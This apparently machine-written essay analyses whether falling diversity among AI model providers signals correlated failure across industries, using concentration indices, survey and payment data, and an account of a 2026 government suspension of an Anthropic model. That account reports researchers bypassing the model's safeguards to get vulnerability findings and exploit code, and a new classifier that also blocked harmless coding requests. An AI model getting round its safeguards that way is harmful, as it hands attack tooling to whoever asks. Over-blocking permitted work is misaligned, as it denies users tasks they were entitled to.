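# Does falling diversity among AI model providers warn of correlated failure across industries?

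## How separate industries come to depend on the same AI models

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains on broad data and other firms adapt to many uses. Training one at the frontier takes money, chips and expertise that few companies have. Companies that train these models and supply them to others, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called providers. Organisations that build a provider's model into their own products or operations are called deployers, and they now include banks, hospitals, law firms and government offices. Deployers vastly outnumber providers, so organisations with nothing else in common can rely on the same model.

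One fault in such a model, or one government order against the company behind it, could therefore disrupt thousands of firms at once. Some writers propose tracking provider diversity, meaning how evenly deployers spread their use across separate providers, and treating a fall in it as an early warning. They point to finance, where, by one well-known account, banks grew more alike in the years before the 2008 crash.

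### From a clinic to a chip factory

Suppose a hospital buys software to draft doctors' notes. The vendor wrote the recording app, the templates and the link to the patient record, but did not train the model that writes the notes. After a consultation, the vendor's server sends the transcript and instructions for writing the note to a model provider's server. The model generates the text, and the vendor's software formats it and shows it to the doctor. The provider often runs the model in a data centre that it rents from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. Nvidia or a competitor designed the chips in that data centre, and a manufacturer such as TSMC, in Taiwan, made them.

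A hospital clinic and a bank's complaints desk might use AI products from different vendors, while a software firm's programmers use a coding assistant from a third. These customers are in separate industries and have separate contracts, but if all three vendors send their requests to the same model, a fault in that model affects all three customers at once.

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to trace real links of this kind in a network of about 9,700 organisations. Some links are indirect. IBM rents models from OpenAI when a client's application needs a larger one, so a company that signed with IBM may be using OpenAI's models. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, gained access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft Azure. A cloud company can thus both supply a model provider with computing infrastructure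 and sell access to that provider's models.

The map also shows suppliers that several AI providers share. Clouds and chip makers are the obvious ones. A less obvious one is Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data and has worked for OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. A deployer that splits its work between two of these providers may still depend on a single data supplier.

Failures at different links in this chain take effect at different speeds. If the data centre that hosts the model loses power and no other takes over, the hospital loses its drafting tool within seconds. If TSMC's factories stopped, models already in service would keep running, but a shortage of new machines would develop over months. A deployer can shorten the chain by downloading a model whose developer has published the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) and running it in-house. The deployer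 then no longer needs the provider's servers, but its copy still has any flaws in the published weights.

### How much a deployer can see

The best figures on dependence come from British finance, which the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority have surveyed four times. In the latest survey, 86% of firms used AI (Jakubowski, 2026, *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*). Outside suppliers provided 39% of the firms' AI systems, up from 17% in 2022 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). They provided 53% of the systems that firms rated high in materiality, roughly those that matter most to the business, up from 35% in 2024.

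*The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) notes that "third-party AI" in these figures covers much besides foundation models, which made up only about a sixth of use cases in the 2024 survey. Firms that buy from outside may also use different suppliers. The figures therefore show dependence on suppliers in general, which is necessary for the worry about shared models but far from sufficient. Finance is also an early adopter of AI. Across the European Union, about 20% of enterprises used any AI technology in 2025, according to Eurostat data reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

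Many of the British firms know little about the AI systems they have bought. Only 24% reported deep knowledge of their third-party systems, against 77% for systems they had built themselves, and 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts instead. The hospital's contract, for example, is for notes and need not name a model, and the vendor may regard its choice of model as a trade secret. The vendor may also send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, or change provider when prices move. Even if the vendor changes nothing, the provider may alter the model. Shelby points out that such a change can cause "silent degradation", in which answers keep arriving on time and in the right format but get worse.

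Regulators use the term "nth party" dependencies for reliance on a supplier's suppliers, their suppliers, and so on up the supply chain. The term came up at a workshop that Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) and other authorities held in October 2025. Most AI and cloud suppliers fall outside financial regulation, according to OSFI's workshop report, *FIFAI II*, so the authorities have a limited view of how a failure would spread.

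A hospital could find out which AI model it relies on by pressing its vendor. But however carefully it checked its own contracts, it would not learn that the ambulance service, the pharmacy chain and the insurer rely on the same model. Only someone who can look across many firms can see a shared dependency. Shelby makes this point about finance, but it doesn't seem to me to depend on any assumption about banks.

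That is the best reason to measure provider diversity across a whole sector or economy. Britain has begun to set up oversight at that level. Its critical third parties regime lets regulators oversee companies whose services the financial system depends on. So far the Treasury has designated arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell cloud computing, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

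### A hundred days or one day

Suppose that each of a hundred firms loses its AI tools for one day in a year. Those failures could fall on a hundred different days or all on the same day. Either way, each firm records one lost day and the total is a hundred, so a risk manager who sees only one firm's record could not tell whether the other firms failed at the same time.

When failures are scattered, a hospital in trouble can borrow staff from a nearby hospital, and a stalled bank's customers can pay with another bank's card. When the failures all happen on the same day, the nearby hospital and the other bank are in trouble too. How much harm this does depends on substitutability, which is how quickly and fully a deployer can move its work to another model or to people.

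Failures are correlated when they hit many firms together more often than they would by chance. They can spread in a cascade, in which one firm's failure causes the next. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) recounts that finance has long defined systemic risk in roughly these terms. Failures can also have a common cause, a single event or flaw that makes several components fail at once. A hospital and a bank that do no business with each other will both be disrupted if they rely on the same model and it stops working.

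Hacker and colleagues also distinguish the failure of a single, widely adopted model from the failure of several models together. Provider diversity protects against the first but much less against the second, because a hundred firms could be spread evenly over ten providers whose models had all learned the same mistake. Assessing the second risk therefore also requires a measure of behavioural diversity, which is how differently the models in use act and err, whoever supplies them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives two reasons why behavioural diversity might be low. Developers train on heavily overlapping data, and some models learn from text that other models wrote.

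### Where the idea came from

A system whose members rely on the same component, or behave in the same way, is called a monoculture, a term from farming. A field with one crop can lose everything to one disease. The standard example is the potato blight behind the Irish famine of the 1840s, which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites alongside the financial crisis of 2007–2008. Ecologists describe variety as a kind of insurance because when conditions harm one species, others respond differently and compensate for the loss.

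Clifford Stoll applied the idea to computer security in 1989, writing about a worm that had spread through the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. He argued that it infected only a couple of thousand of some fifty thousand machines because the rest ran other operating systems. Dan Geer, a security researcher, later made the same case against the dominance of Microsoft Windows. The analogy with plant disease is close, since an attack written for one system usually fails on another, much as a plant disease infects only its hosts. The counterargument has always been that standard software is cheaper and that, with so many people using it, someone finds and fixes the bugs sooner.

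Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) moved the discussion from software to decisions. In its model, two firms hire from one pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter, who makes independent mistakes, or with an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, there is an algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that each firm will prefer whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both kept their recruiters. When they share a ranking, the firm that picks second no longer adds an independent assessment. In this model, the monoculture results from each firm's sensible choice, and it makes hiring worse even when the algorithm works as intended.

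Raghavan has since become more sceptical, and in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They also warn against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture. Critics commonly object that a shared hiring algorithm will shut more people out of work. Hedden and Raghavan answer that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people left without one is fixed too, however many algorithms firms use. That seems right for hiring but does not help much with outages, because the amount of work that stalls when a shared model goes down is not fixed. Hedden and Raghavan grant that several different algorithms hold more information than one of equal quality, although a single system that combined them all could do as well or better.

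Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England and the ecologist Robert May applied the ecological argument to banking in 2011, and central banks later viewed AI in a similar way. In *The rise of artificial intelligence*, an article for the European Central Bank (ECB), Leitner, Singh and colleagues (2024) warned that operational risk and too-big-to-fail problems may increase if financial firms use AI widely and its suppliers are concentrated. The ECB said then that adoption in European finance was "in the early stages", according to Cyprus Mail's *AI's use in finance may need new rules, ECB says* (2024). In November 2026, the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) stated the concern without that condition, listing "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" among the things that amplify operational risk. This change of wording is not a measurement of the risk. When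 the Canadian workshop asked participants to pick up to two main contributors to systemic risk from AI, 32% chose third-party concentration and 44% chose autonomous AI that influences markets. Participants also generally thought that firms should choose their own suppliers, which leaves little room for a rule that forces diversification.

### The argument in five premises

Treating a concentrated supply chain as an early warning of correlated failure requires five premises, any one of which could be false even if the other four are true.

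1. Provider diversity is falling. It may not be, if new providers and downloadable models are drawing use away from the leaders even as the leaders grow.
2. Low provider diversity makes joint failure likelier. This could fail if a few large providers are much more reliable than many small ones would be, or if deployers can switch within minutes.
3. Loss of diversity preceded the 2008 crash. This is a claim about history. Banks might have been just as alike for decades beforehand, or have differed in ways that a crude measure misses.
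4. People can read such a loss as a warning in time to act. An early-warning signal has to change before a failure, and reliably enough to act on. Low diversity might instead be a structural vulnerability, a lasting condition that makes a failure larger or likelier and gives no hint of when it will come.
5. The financial case carries over to AI supply. Banks lend to one another and sell the same assets into the same falling market, whereas most deployers rent a service.

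The argument that shared AI models make firms fail together does not depend on the banking history, so someone who rejects that history can still think a concentrated AI supply is dangerous. But they would lose the precedent for treating a decline in diversity as a sign that trouble is near.

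## How provider diversity is measured, and whether it is falling

A bare count of providers is a poor guide to diversity. If ten companies supply a market and one of them has 91% of the business, the other nine hardly matter. Economists usually deal with this by using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares:

$$H = p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_n^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of provider $i$, written as a fraction. If four providers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, the squares of their shares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, and $H$ is their sum, 0.30. $H$ is 1 for a monopoly and close to 0 for a market with very many tiny providers.

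The effective number of providers is one divided by the index. It is the number of equally used providers that would produce the same concentration, since $n$ equally used providers give an index of $1/n$. For the four providers in the example, it is 1/0.30, or about 3.3.

If shares are measured by number of deployers and each deployer uses one provider, $H$ is also the chance that two deployers picked at random (with replacement) depend on the same company. In the example, a hospital and a bank picked this way would have a 30% chance of sharing a provider. Antitrust lawyers use the same index, but their concern is prices. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market counts as highly concentrated when $H$ is above 0.18, which is equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 effective suppliers. Nobody derived that threshold from the risk of joint failure.

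### Ten providers that count as fewer than two

The effective number treats any two providers as completely different, so it misses the danger that several models have all learned the same mistake.

Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold proposed a remedy in 2012, in work on the diversity of species. In the version that matches the index above, diversity is

$$D = \frac{1}{\sum_{i,j} p_i Z_{ij} p_j}$$

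where $Z_{ij}$ is the similarity of models $i$ and $j$, from 0 for models with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. Each model has a similarity of 1 with itself. If all the other similarities are 0, $D$ is just the effective number.

The four providers count for less if every pair of different models has a similarity of 0.6. Two random picks land on the same provider 30% of the time, which contributes 0.30, and on different ones 70% of the time, which contributes 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. The total is 0.72, so the four providers count as 1/0.72, or about 1.4, down from 3.3 when they were wholly distinct. Ten equal providers would count as only 1.6, and even a million could not exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7. At that level of similarity, adding providers is a very weak defence against shared mistakes, and a deployer would do better to look for a model that errs differently.

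The 0.6 is only an illustration, though researchers have measured how often real models err together. The right value also depends on the type of failure. If a court bans one of two companies with almost identical models, the other could keep operating, so their similarity for that event is near 0. If both run in one data centre, their similarity for a power cut there is 1. A single diversity score for AI supply would therefore have to average over very different dangers, and the result would be hard to interpret.

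### Every firm diversified, the system uniform

If ninety firms use three providers, the effective number for the whole system is 3 whether thirty firms rely solely on each provider or every firm splits its work evenly among all three. The index therefore does not distinguish between these arrangements.

Each firm in the first arrangement has one supplier, while each firm in the second has an effective three and would look well diversified to its risk manager. Ecologists divide the diversity of a whole region by that of a typical site within it, and the same method works here. It gives three distinct kinds of firm in the first arrangement (3 divided by 1) but only one in the second (3 divided by 3), because all ninety firms there have the same suppliers.

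Suppose ninety firms rely on three AI providers. If each provider serves thirty firms, one provider's failure cuts off thirty firms and leaves sixty untouched. If every firm instead splits its work equally among all three, the same failure takes away a third of each firm's capacity at once, and all ninety turn to the same two remaining providers for help. The second arrangement may still be better if those two have spare capacity. But advising each firm to spread its suppliers does not by itself make the system more diverse.

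### Where the 88% comes from

The most widely repeated figure on concentration is that three providers take 88% of enterprise spending on model APIs, the interfaces through which a company's software sends requests to a model. The figure comes from *2025*, the annual report on enterprise AI by the American venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, which puts Anthropic at 40%, OpenAI at 27% and Google at 21% (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025).

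The 88% figure is an estimate of American enterprise spending, based on a survey rather than invoices. In November 2025, an outside research firm asked 495 decision-makers at American companies what share of their AI workloads ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the size of each company's AI use and checked the results against public financial figures where it could. Menlo describes the 88% in terms of "usage" and explains in a footnote that the shares approximate dollars.

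Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, which it ranked first. It discloses this with an asterisk beside Anthropic's name, but others tend to omit the asterisk when they repeat the number.

Menlo has made such estimates for each year since 2023. Menlo Ventures (2025) also published shares for the middle of 2025, and Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) extends the series to September 2026. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) reports that the latest survey covered nearly 400 American decision-makers. The last column of the table is calculated from Menlo's shares.

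| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Everyone else | Effective number of providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50% | 12% | 7% | 31% | 2.7–3.7 |
| 2024 | 34% | 24% | – | 42%, including Google | 2.9–5.8 |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% | 23% | 4.3–4.7 |
| Late 2025 | 27% | 40% | 21% | 12% | 3.4–3.6 |
| September 2026 | 31% | 55% | 9% | 5% | 2.4–2.5 |

The ranges reflect uncertainty about the smaller providers. The low end assumes that the unnamed remainder all went to one company, and the high end that it went to countless tiny ones. (For mid-2025 the calculation also uses Menlo's separate figures of 9% for Meta's Llama and 1% for DeepSeek.)

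On these figures, diversity seems to have risen and then fallen. OpenAI had half the market in 2023 but lost share as Anthropic and Google grew, and by mid-2025 the market had more than four effective providers. Then Anthropic pulled ahead and Google's share fell. The effective number of providers is lowest in September 2026, even if a single company held the whole unnamed 31% in 2023.

The combined share of the three companies is an unreliable guide to changes in diversity. It rose from 69% in 2023 to 88% in late 2025, but the effective number of providers may not have fallen at all, because the three had become more equal in share. The combined share then rose only from 88% to 95%, while the effective number of providers fell by one. The widely cited 88% is therefore poor evidence that diversity has fallen, and the following year's figure is much better evidence.

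Some of the drop in the table between mid-2025 and late 2025 may come from a change in what was measured, because the mid-2025 shares measure usage and the late-2025 shares approximate spending. The drop over the following year does not have this problem, since both figures are for API spending.

### Does the investor's stake matter?

If Menlo's estimate favors Anthropic over OpenAI, that bias could change which company ranks first, but it could not explain the low effective number of providers. The two companies together have 86% of the market in the 2026 estimate, so the effective number can be at most about 2.6, which it reaches when each has 43%. Only a large undercount of Google or the smaller providers could bias the number that far downward.

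As a rough check on Menlo's survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* puts OpenAI's share of enterprise spending on models at about 56%. The venture-capital firm a16z is an investor in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* points out, so each firm's survey gives the largest share to a company the firm has invested in. The a16z survey polled 100 executives at very large companies, a narrower group than Menlo's. The executives expected OpenAI to receive 53% of spending in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, which gives an effective number of 2.8 or 2.9 providers.

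The two surveys show different market leaders but fairly similar levels of concentration. They also differ on how concentration is changing. In the a16z survey, OpenAI was losing share to both rivals, which would make the market more diverse.

Payment records support Menlo's picture of a market with two large companies and very little else, and they don't depend on anyone's memory of their workloads. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, tracks what its customers spend on tokens, the fragments of text by which providers meter and charge for API use. In the week ending October 23, 2026, 60.5% of this spending went to Anthropic, 35.1% to OpenAI and 1.9% to Google, which gives an effective number of 2.0 providers. The data cover only customers who use one particular Ramp product, and Ramp warns that the data are not representative of all AI spending on its platform.

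### Counting firms instead of dollars

Ramp also counts how many firms pay each provider anything, and that measure shows the opposite trend. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes Ramp's series since 2023. The share of firms paying OpenAI jumped early in 2023 and was still growing for most of 2025. Anthropic gained steadily from 2024 and then very quickly in early 2026. OpenAI was far ahead at the start of the series, but the two leaders were almost level by the end.

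Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) gives the figures for October 2025. VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026) gives those for April 2026 and the change over the preceding year, from which one can calculate the April 2025 figures. The newest figures are in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, a monthly letter by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian (2026).

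| Month | Firms paying OpenAI | Firms paying Anthropic | Effective number, these two only |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | about 32% | about 9% | 1.5 |
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% | 1.7 |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% | 2.0 |
| October 2026 | 40.6% | 44.8% | 2.0 |

The effective number cannot exceed 2.0 because the calculation includes only two companies, so its trend is useful but its level means little. Ramp's sample also grew from more than 50,000 firms to more than 85,000 during 2026, which makes the last two rows hard to compare closely. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is now gaining on the two leaders. In October 2026, 6.3% of firms were its paying customers, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Including it raises the effective number to 2.3.

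These counts omit Google, and FRED Blog notes that they leave out employees who use free tools such as Google's Gemini. A survey by Enterprise Technology Research does include Google. SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now?* (2026) reports that by March 2026, 56% of enterprises were using OpenAI's models and planned to continue, 48% Anthropic's and 40% Google's. A year earlier the figures were about 62%, 21% and 27%. If an enterprise's use of each provider counts as one unit, the effective number of providers among these three rose from 2.4 to 2.9.

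The first premise, that provider diversity is falling, therefore holds for API spending over the past year but not for the number of firms using each provider.

### Why money and firms point in opposite directions

Kharazian reports that in Ramp's data, 1% of businesses, fewer than a thousand firms, account for 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. Most of these firms are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. A diversity index based on spending therefore largely measures which models programmers prefer, and it could fall sharply even if no hospital changed its supplier.

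Price changes can also affect concentration measured by spending. Between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, 2026, OpenAI's share of token spending on Ramp fell by 9 percentage points, but its share of token volume fell by only about 3. The average price of OpenAI's tokens fell by 42% over those four weeks, while Anthropic's fell by 16%. Much of OpenAI's apparent loss therefore came from charging less for its tokens. Someone looking only at spending shares would have seen concentration rise and might have concluded that customers were leaving OpenAI.

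Counting firms seems the better starting point for judging whether many industries could fail together, since a hospital and a bank each count once. But a firm with one employee's chatbot subscription also counts as much as an insurer that processes every claim with a model. Ideally, each firm would be weighted by the harm it would suffer if the model stopped, though no survey measures this.

The count also hides the many firms that now pay more than one provider. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses on Ramp paid both OpenAI and Anthropic early in 2026, twice the share of a year before. The October figures imply that the overlap has kept growing. OpenAI's 40.6% and Anthropic's 44.8% add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of firms paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of firms, or half of those that buy AI, must have paid both.

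Whether a second provider protects a firm depends on how the firm uses it. Kharazian suggests that firms may buy from both companies because their engineers prefer one model and their sales team another, or because they are trying out a second supplier before settling on one. The second provider is not a standby in either case. If the engineers cannot work without one provider and the sales team cannot work without the other, the failure of either company would hurt the firm, whereas before it depended on only one. But the firm already has a contract and some experience with an alternative, so it should be able to switch faster. The half of AI buyers who pay both companies also somewhat resemble the ninety firms with identical suppliers.

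### What open-weight models add

Open models, whose weights are published, should increase provider diversity, because any company with enough computing power can run them. How much they have done so again depends on whether the market is measured by tokens or by spending. Menlo estimates that open models handled 19% of American enterprise token use in September 2026, up from 11% a year earlier, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. The two shares differ because open models cost less, averaging $0.13 per million tokens against about $0.70 for closed ones, according to Yue's report. If usage within each group is split among developers in the same proportions as spending, the whole market has about 3.3 effective providers by usage, compared with 2.4 by spending.

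Usage looks very different on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach models from dozens of companies through one connection. Menlo also has a stake in OpenRouter. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 31% at the start of December 2025 to 78% in late November 2026, though closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. The marketplace attracts customers who want to compare and switch models, so its data probably overstate how freely the average deployer chooses. Measuring usage in tokens also gives more weight to automated work. In October, a typical request from an AI agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to finish a task, contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a typical human request.

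At first the growth of open models spread out OpenRouter's traffic. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz (June 2026), found the lead split among Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and many smaller providers. By early December one open model, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, was far ahead, processing 77.8 trillion tokens in a week (OpenRouter, *LLM Rankings*). That is 31% of all OpenRouter traffic if the total was still near late November's 250 trillion tokens a week. A year earlier the most popular model had 12%.

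The same thing has happened among the open models that enterprises pay for. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 61% of this spending, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, GLM with 11%, Llama with 7% and Qwen with 3%. The effective number is 2.4, so this part of the market is as concentrated as the whole. Four of the five models come from Chinese companies, which together have 89% of the spending, and an American order against Chinese models would affect all four at once. A year earlier, Llama was the most widely adopted open model among enterprises, and Chinese models made up about a tenth of enterprises' open-model use.

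Two recent releases could reduce this concentration. The Next Web reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 in late October 2026. Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo, which The Rundown AI described as a pitch for an American alternative to Chinese models. Both appeared after Menlo's survey closed in September. Only 0.2% of firms on Ramp paid Mistral that month.

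Few ordinary businesses seem to use open models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that 6.4% of AI-buying firms used platforms that offer them, and said this likely overestimates open-model use because the platforms also sell access to closed models. An earlier letter, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), reported that 96.4% of the firms on such platforms also used OpenAI or Anthropic. For these firms, open models supplement closed ones and may serve as a fallback.

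A closed provider both develops and runs its models, whereas open weights let other companies run them. The number of companies that run models for OpenRouter's customers grew from 78 to 131 in a year, and several of them often serve the same model. If one host goes down, a deployer can switch to another, but switching doesn't help with a flaw in the weights, because every host serves the same weights. Measuring diversity among open models therefore requires two effective numbers, one of hosts for outages and one of developers for errors.

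### Clouds and chips

The same calculation can be applied to the companies that supply the providers. In the earlier example, four providers had shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the largest and third-largest rent from the same cloud company and the other two each use a separate one, the shares exposed to a failure at each cloud company are 60%, 30% and 10%. The index is then 0.46, and the effective number falls from 3.3 to 2.2 even though no deployer has changed provider.

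The cloud infrastructure market is less concentrated than the market for AI models. Synergy Research Group put Amazon at 29%, Microsoft at 20% and Google at 13% of world spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, with the rest split among much smaller companies. That is as concentrated as a market with six or seven equal-sized suppliers. But these shares cover every kind of cloud computing, and fewer companies probably control the capacity to run frontier models.

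Chip-making is more concentrated. TrendForce, a market-research firm, estimated that TSMC had about 70% of the world's contract chip-making revenue in mid-2025, so the effective number of manufacturers is at most about two. A provider that buys chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon may appear well diversified, but TSMC manufactures the main AI chips of all three. As the case of the stopped factories in Taiwan showed, a failure at this level would take months to reach deployers, so including it in the same index as server outages would combine risks that act at very different speeds.

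### The missing data

A provider's market share depends on how the market is defined, and published estimates of the market's size cover different things. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four well-known figures for 2025, which range from Menlo's $37 billion to a Gartner forecast of $1.478 trillion, about forty times as much. Shares can differ even within one report. Menlo's latest gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a combined 69% of all enterprise spending on deploying AI, up from 50%, while its figures for each company imply that the three receive 95% of API spending. Both can be right, because the larger total also includes applications from other companies.

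Companies that report using those applications may not know which provider's models they depend on. Morning Consult's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), a survey of about 3,000 American managers, found that Microsoft Copilot had the widest adoption in large enterprises. Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models and began offering Anthropic's in it too in 2025, so a company that names Copilot in a survey has not identified its provider. The Ramp counts also miss this dependence because they leave out AI features inside other software, such as the hospital's drafting tool in the earlier example.

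Nearly all the figures above are also American. Provider shares could be quite different in a European or Asian economy, and the world market could be more diverse than any one country's if countries rely on different providers.

The most serious gap is that Ramp does not publish each provider's share within each sector. It publishes adoption by provider and, separately, adoption by sector, which in September 2026 ranged from 33% of firms in accommodation and food to 80% in information. Hospitals and banks might each be split evenly between Anthropic and OpenAI, or all the hospitals might use one and all the banks the other. The national index could be the same in both cases, but in the second an outage at one provider would affect every hospital in the country.

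## When a provider becomes unavailable: the arithmetic and the incidents

Suppose that 1,000 firms all use one AI provider, which is down on 1% of days. An average of 10 firms a day lose service, but the losses all fall on the 1% of days when every firm loses it at once. If the same firms were spread evenly over ten providers, each down on 1% of days independently of the rest, the average would still be 10 firms a day, because each provider's outages would affect an average of one firm a day.

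With ten providers, however, outages are more frequent and usually much smaller. The chance that all ten are working on a given day is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%, so at least one is down on 9.6% of days. That is about 35 days a year, against fewer than four with a single provider. On nearly all of those 35 days only one provider fails, and 900 firms carry on as usual. Two or more fail together on about three days every two years. Five or more, enough to stop at least half the firms, fail together about once in 110,000 years.

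Concentration therefore changes the size of the worst day and leaves the average alone. If providers are equally reliable and fail independently, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index $H$ captures this effect exactly. Suppose $N$ firms each use one provider, and every provider is down on a fraction $q$ of days. The number of firms down on a given day then has a standard deviation (roughly, its typical distance from the average) of

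$$\sigma = N\sqrt{q(1-q)H}$$

$\sigma$ is about 99 firms when there is one provider and 31 when there are ten. If the 1,000 firms had been split among providers in the same proportions as American API spending in Menlo's estimates, $\sigma$ would have risen from about 53 firms in late 2025 to about 64 in September 2026.

Simultaneous failures do more harm than scattered ones, as the earlier example of a hundred firms showed. If harm grows with the square of the number of firms down at once, so that doubling the failures quadruples the harm, then the average harm is about nine times as large with one provider as with ten.

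A dominant provider might make up for this by being more reliable. A single provider that is down on only 0.1% of days gives almost the same standard deviation as ten that are each down on 1%, with a tenth as many lost days. But when it failed, it would still stop all 1,000 firms. A firm that just wants fewer interruptions would choose the one reliable provider, while a regulator who fears a total stoppage might still prefer the ten.

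### The floor that more providers cannot remove

The ten providers in this example share nothing, whereas real ones rent from the same clouds and buy the same chips. Suppose that they all depend on one shared layer, which fails on a fraction $s$ of days, independently of the providers' own faults. The chance that all $n$ providers are down on a given day is

$$s + (1-s)\,q^n$$

The second term shrinks quickly as $n$ grows, but the first stays constant, so all the providers go down together at least as often as the shared layer does, however many there are. The table gives the expected number of days in ten years if each provider is down on 1% of days and the shared layer on 0.1%.

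| Equal providers | Some firms down | At least half down | All firms down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 76 | 76 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 112 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 353 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

An average of 11 firms fail per day in every row. Adding a second provider removes nine-tenths of the days on which every firm fails, and adding a third removes most of the days on which half do. Further providers barely reduce large failures, because the shared layer causes nearly all the rest.

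Two equal providers are worse than one only in that at least half the firms go down together nearly twice as often. Unequal shares can remove much of the benefit of a third or fourth provider. Anthropic had 55% of API spending in Menlo's September 2026 estimate. If firms were split that way, more than half would go down whenever Anthropic did, and the table's middle column would read 40 days, the same as for a monopoly.

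### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted organisations for defensive work, such as finding software flaws before attackers do. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, the company received an export-control directive from the US government. The directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive.

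The directive did not bar Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which also sells access to Anthropic's models. The researchers had found a way to prompt Fable that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and all eight other models it tried could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious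 interest in that result, though it named the models.

Access came back in stages. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned to Anthropic's own platforms on July 1, after a suspension of between 18 and 19 days. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

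Before restoring Fable, Anthropic added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. It also stopped harmless coding requests more often than before and passed them to Opus 4.8. A firm that had tested its software on the earlier version would have had to test it again.

### What anyone could have lost after three days

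Accounts of the case disagree about who had access to Fable and who lost it. Tunguz writes that it "went dark outside the United States", and the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) says the restrictions applied to users outside America. Both descriptions fit the government's order better than Anthropic's response, which cut off Americans too.

Anthropic described Fable as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which is hard to reconcile with the terms of its release. Verdict reported that it was available to developers through the API and to customers on the paid Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. The figure may count the people Fable could reach through other companies' products, but it can hardly be the number who had come to rely on it since Tuesday. The release was clearly general, though. AWS (2026) offered the model through two of its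 services, and Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* says that Kilo, which connects programmers to more than 500 models, gave it to all its users on the first day.

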